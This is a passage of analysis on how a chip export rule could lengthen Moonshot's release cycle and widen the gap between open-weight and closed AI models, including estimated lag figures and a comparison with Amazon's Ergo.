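Even a delay of that size could change the open-weight lag considerably. Suppose each new Moonshot model arrived 64 days behind the closed models, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Just before the next release, the lag would reach about eight months if releases were six months apart, or about 14 months if they were a year apart. With yearly releases, the models would probably also be further behind on arrival. Other developers could fill part of the gap, since Amazon's Ergo is only about six months behind and the rule does not target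 American companies.

More efficient recipes could weaken the rule over time, because Moonshot would need fewer chips for the same result. For now, the forecast suggests that chips limit Moonshot more than skill does. The company has experienced staff and makes one of the best coding assistants, but it expects its major releases to take twice as long without the overseas chips.
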